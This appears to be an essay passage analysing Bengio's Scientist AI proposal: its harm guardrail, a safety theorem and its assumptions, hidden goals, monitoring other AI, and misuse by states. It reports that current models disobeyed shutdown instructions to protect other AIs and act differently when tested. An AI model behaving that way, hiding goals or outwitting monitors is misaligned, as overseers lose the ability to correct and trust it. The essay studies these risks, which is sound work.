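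The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answer. It measures the increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the harm happens and the chance that it doesn't. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of a coup from 1% to 2%, an increase of 0.70, but allow one that raised it from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41. It would therefore give less protection to a country already close to a coup.

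### What the proof covers

The July 2026 version of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, it would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than its designers accept.

They sort all possible predictors into groups by how far each one is from the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. At every stage of training,

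$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If *C* is instead a trillion, the upper limit is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof is short, and its value depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The researchers have arguments for this but no measurements. They expect *R* to be small because a serious harm would require many compatible errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users before the chatbot severely harmed them all. If each misjudgment had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10<sup>20,000</sup>. They expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones.

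The result explicitly excludes misuse by people, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, users who try to trick the system, and agents built on top of it.

The theorem applies to whatever harm the designers specify. The researchers' examples include the concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, so a well-meaning operator could set the guardrail to block answers that would lead to this. But the ministry could specify an opposition victory as the harm, and the theorem would still apply.

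### Objections to the assumptions

The chatbot figure depends on the errors being independent, but one fault could cause all of them. A predictor that wrongly assumed anything a doctor had approved was safe might misjudge all 10,000 messages. If one predictor in a million had that fault, *R* would be around one in a million. Bengio and colleagues call their figure illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

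A more worrying version of this objection is that the network might develop a hidden goal that coordinates its errors. The researchers reply that such a predictor would have to depart from the training target on many safety questions, and that training must include enough of those questions to penalise those departures. This reply works only if the questions cover the situations in which the hidden goal would affect the answers. Testers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but the researchers concede that failing to find any wouldn't prove that *R* is small.

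Training could also favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature with accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors that are equally close to the target, to see whether anything that influences training also predicts which ones are dangerous. If something does, *C* could be large.

It is also uncertain whether the system would understand what "true" means in politics. It can learn the difference between facts and claims from mathematics and computer programs, but nearly everything it reads about governments' intentions is a claim someone made. The researchers expect it to learn the difference in politics too, because a single fact often explains what many different people say. For example, a bank's low reserves can explain a minister's denial, a journalist's report and a trader's panic. The researchers treat this as an assumption that developers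 need to test, and the result matters to the ministry because most of its questions are about politics.

The network might also encode beliefs that never appear in its written output. The design requires the explainer to produce reasons in ordinary language that contribute to the forecast, so the system can't simply attach a plausible story to a number it reached another way. The researchers say this solves only part of the problem.

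Even a perfect predictor could do harm gradually. Suppose a guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a coup by more than 0.5. Fifty answers that each raised them by 0.1 would all pass and, if their effects added up, would raise the chance of a coup from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole series of answers. Their safety argument holds only if the total risk from an ideal predictor stays within the limit, which the theorem doesn't prove.

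### Misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a very capable AI is less likely to take control from everybody if it reliably does what its operators want. But that reliability can also make it more useful to an aspiring dictator, who needs an AI that will carry out a long plan. The remaining danger therefore depends on who the operators are.

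They don't think this trade-off is inevitable. In principle, an AI that served everyone's interests wouldn't help one group oppress the rest. But today's methods for teaching models to follow instructions can train them to follow anyone's, and a little extra training can remove a model's refusals.

Their argument is mainly about agents that pursue goals and are better than people at almost all intellectual work. It applies in one respect to a predictor without goals, because a tyrant could use its honest answers as well as a parliament could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also points out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

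Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that making an AI less of an agent may increase the risk of misuse. A superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, whereas a system without goals can't resist. If the ministry asks which students will organise a protest, the predictor would refuse only because of its guardrail, which the ministry can change.

But an agent can do much more for someone who misuses it. If the ministry has only a forecaster, it still needs police to arrest the students, and some officers may refuse or warn the press. Agents could watch the cameras, write the warrants and perhaps control robots that make the arrests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that agency makes misuse more severe in systems less capable than the ones they mainly discuss.

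An agent's ability to refuse orders is most useful against customers who can only rent access to the model. A state that has its own copy can retrain it until it obeys. For such a state, a forecaster is probably less dangerous than an agent, because a government with only a forecaster still needs police to carry out its orders, and a police force is harder to replace than a model is to retrain.

### The science half

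In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up science, checking the actions of other AI, and helping people build more intelligent AI safely. Speeding up science and helping build more intelligent AI could shift power more than forecasting elections or wars.

A system that only gives probabilities can help choose experiments. Suppose there are two equally likely theories of a disease. One experiment would succeed 90% of the time if the first theory were true and 10% of the time if the second were. Another would succeed 60% or 40% of the time. The value of each experiment is the uncertainty it is expected to remove:

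$$\text{information gain}=H(\text{theory})-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{theory}\mid\text{result})\big]$$

*H* measures uncertainty in bits and equals 1 when two theories are equally likely. The first experiment removes 0.53 bits on average and the second only 0.03, so a laboratory should run the first unless it costs about 18 times as much. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio proposed using the predictor to choose experiments in this way, with a guardrail to reject those that might hurt people.

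The predictor could also search for new substances. If 100 of a million chemical compounds would work as a drug, a laboratory that tests 1,000 at random will probably find none of them. If the predictor flags 90% of the compounds that work and 0.1% of the others, its list will contain about 1,090 compounds, and testing 1,000 of them will find about 83 drugs. A laboratory could use the same method to look for poisons. Wrongly flagging a compound wastes one test, whereas wrongly flagging someone as a protest organiser may put an innocent person in prison. Compounds, unlike people, also can't change their behaviour to avoid detection.

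Discoveries stay useful longer than forecasts. A forecast of who will win an election is useless after the vote, but a new weapon may work for decades. Building the weapon still takes factories and time, and rivals may copy it, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. A new medicine could make its owner rich, but it gives less direct control over other people than a weapon does, and governments can regulate its price.

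Discoveries about AI are probably the most dangerous for the balance of power, because each improvement can help find the next. They could produce the very fast jump in capability that Christiano thought might give one group a decisive advantage. Bengio wants an honest system to do this research because a deceptive agent could hide flaws in its successors. An honest system would protect its operator from sabotage by the AI, but not others from an operator who got far ahead.

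The science half therefore seems riskier than the forecasting half, although nobody has measured either risk. A separate science system may also add little, since general models such as GPT-6 Astra already solve research problems in mathematics cheaply. Laboratory science may be different, because an experiment costs more and takes longer than checking a proof.

### Compared with the general agents of 2026

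Companies already sell general agents, while Scientist AI is still mostly a design. In the spring of 2026, Bengio planned to train small versions from scratch and to adapt existing models. He told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars. The mathematical guarantees apply only to systems trained from scratch, though he thinks an adapted model might still be safe enough to be useful.

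The forecasting systems that companies sell today don't have these guarantees. Most combine ordinary commercial models with a scaffold, so they are narrow mainly in what they output. If the underlying model has a hidden goal, its forecasts could be dishonest.

Scientist AI should carry a much lower risk of loss of control than a general agent if the assumptions behind it hold. Bengio says that current models have disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down, and that the most advanced ones behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Part of the predictor's advantage comes from not being allowed to act. A developer could put the same limit on a general model by letting it return only a number. This would stop it from sending emails or moving money, but it could still return a deliberately false number.

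A general agent and a narrow predictor differ less in how much dangerous knowledge they can give a user. An agent can write out a recipe and help with each step, while someone using a predictor has to ask many questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 tests in which people with access to a language model did not plan biological attacks significantly better than people with only the internet. They also cite evidence from 2025 that models were becoming more useful for such work, although an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

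Scientist AI's predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a long plan in pursuit of a hidden goal. The lack of memory also makes it harder to notice a user who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking questions. The guardrail can catch this only if the scaffold gives it the user's earlier questions.

Scientist AI's clearest advantage is as a check on other AI. Wiblin said in the interview that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself, which makes little sense if the company doesn't trust the model. He thought even a less intelligent predictor would be useful as an independent judge. Bengio agreed but warned that an agent might outwit a much weaker monitor. Training an equally capable monitor would roughly double the cost of computing, though he thinks a guardrail could need less computing because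 it specialises in predicting harm.

This check could also help a dictator. A ruler who wanted AI agents to run his police would have to worry that they would turn against him. An honest predictor that warned him of their disloyalty would make it safer for him to rely on them. This is another case where reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse.

A specialised forecaster would add little to the power of an operator who already has a good general agent. Alexander estimates that ordinary models are six months to a year behind the best specialised forecasters. An agent can also act on its own forecasts. A law that banned specialised forecasters but allowed agents would therefore take little power away from the ministry. Replacing its agents with a forecaster would take away much more, because the ministry would again need people to carry out its plans. But LawZero has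 its own plans for agents, so Scientist AI is more likely to be used alongside agents than to replace them.
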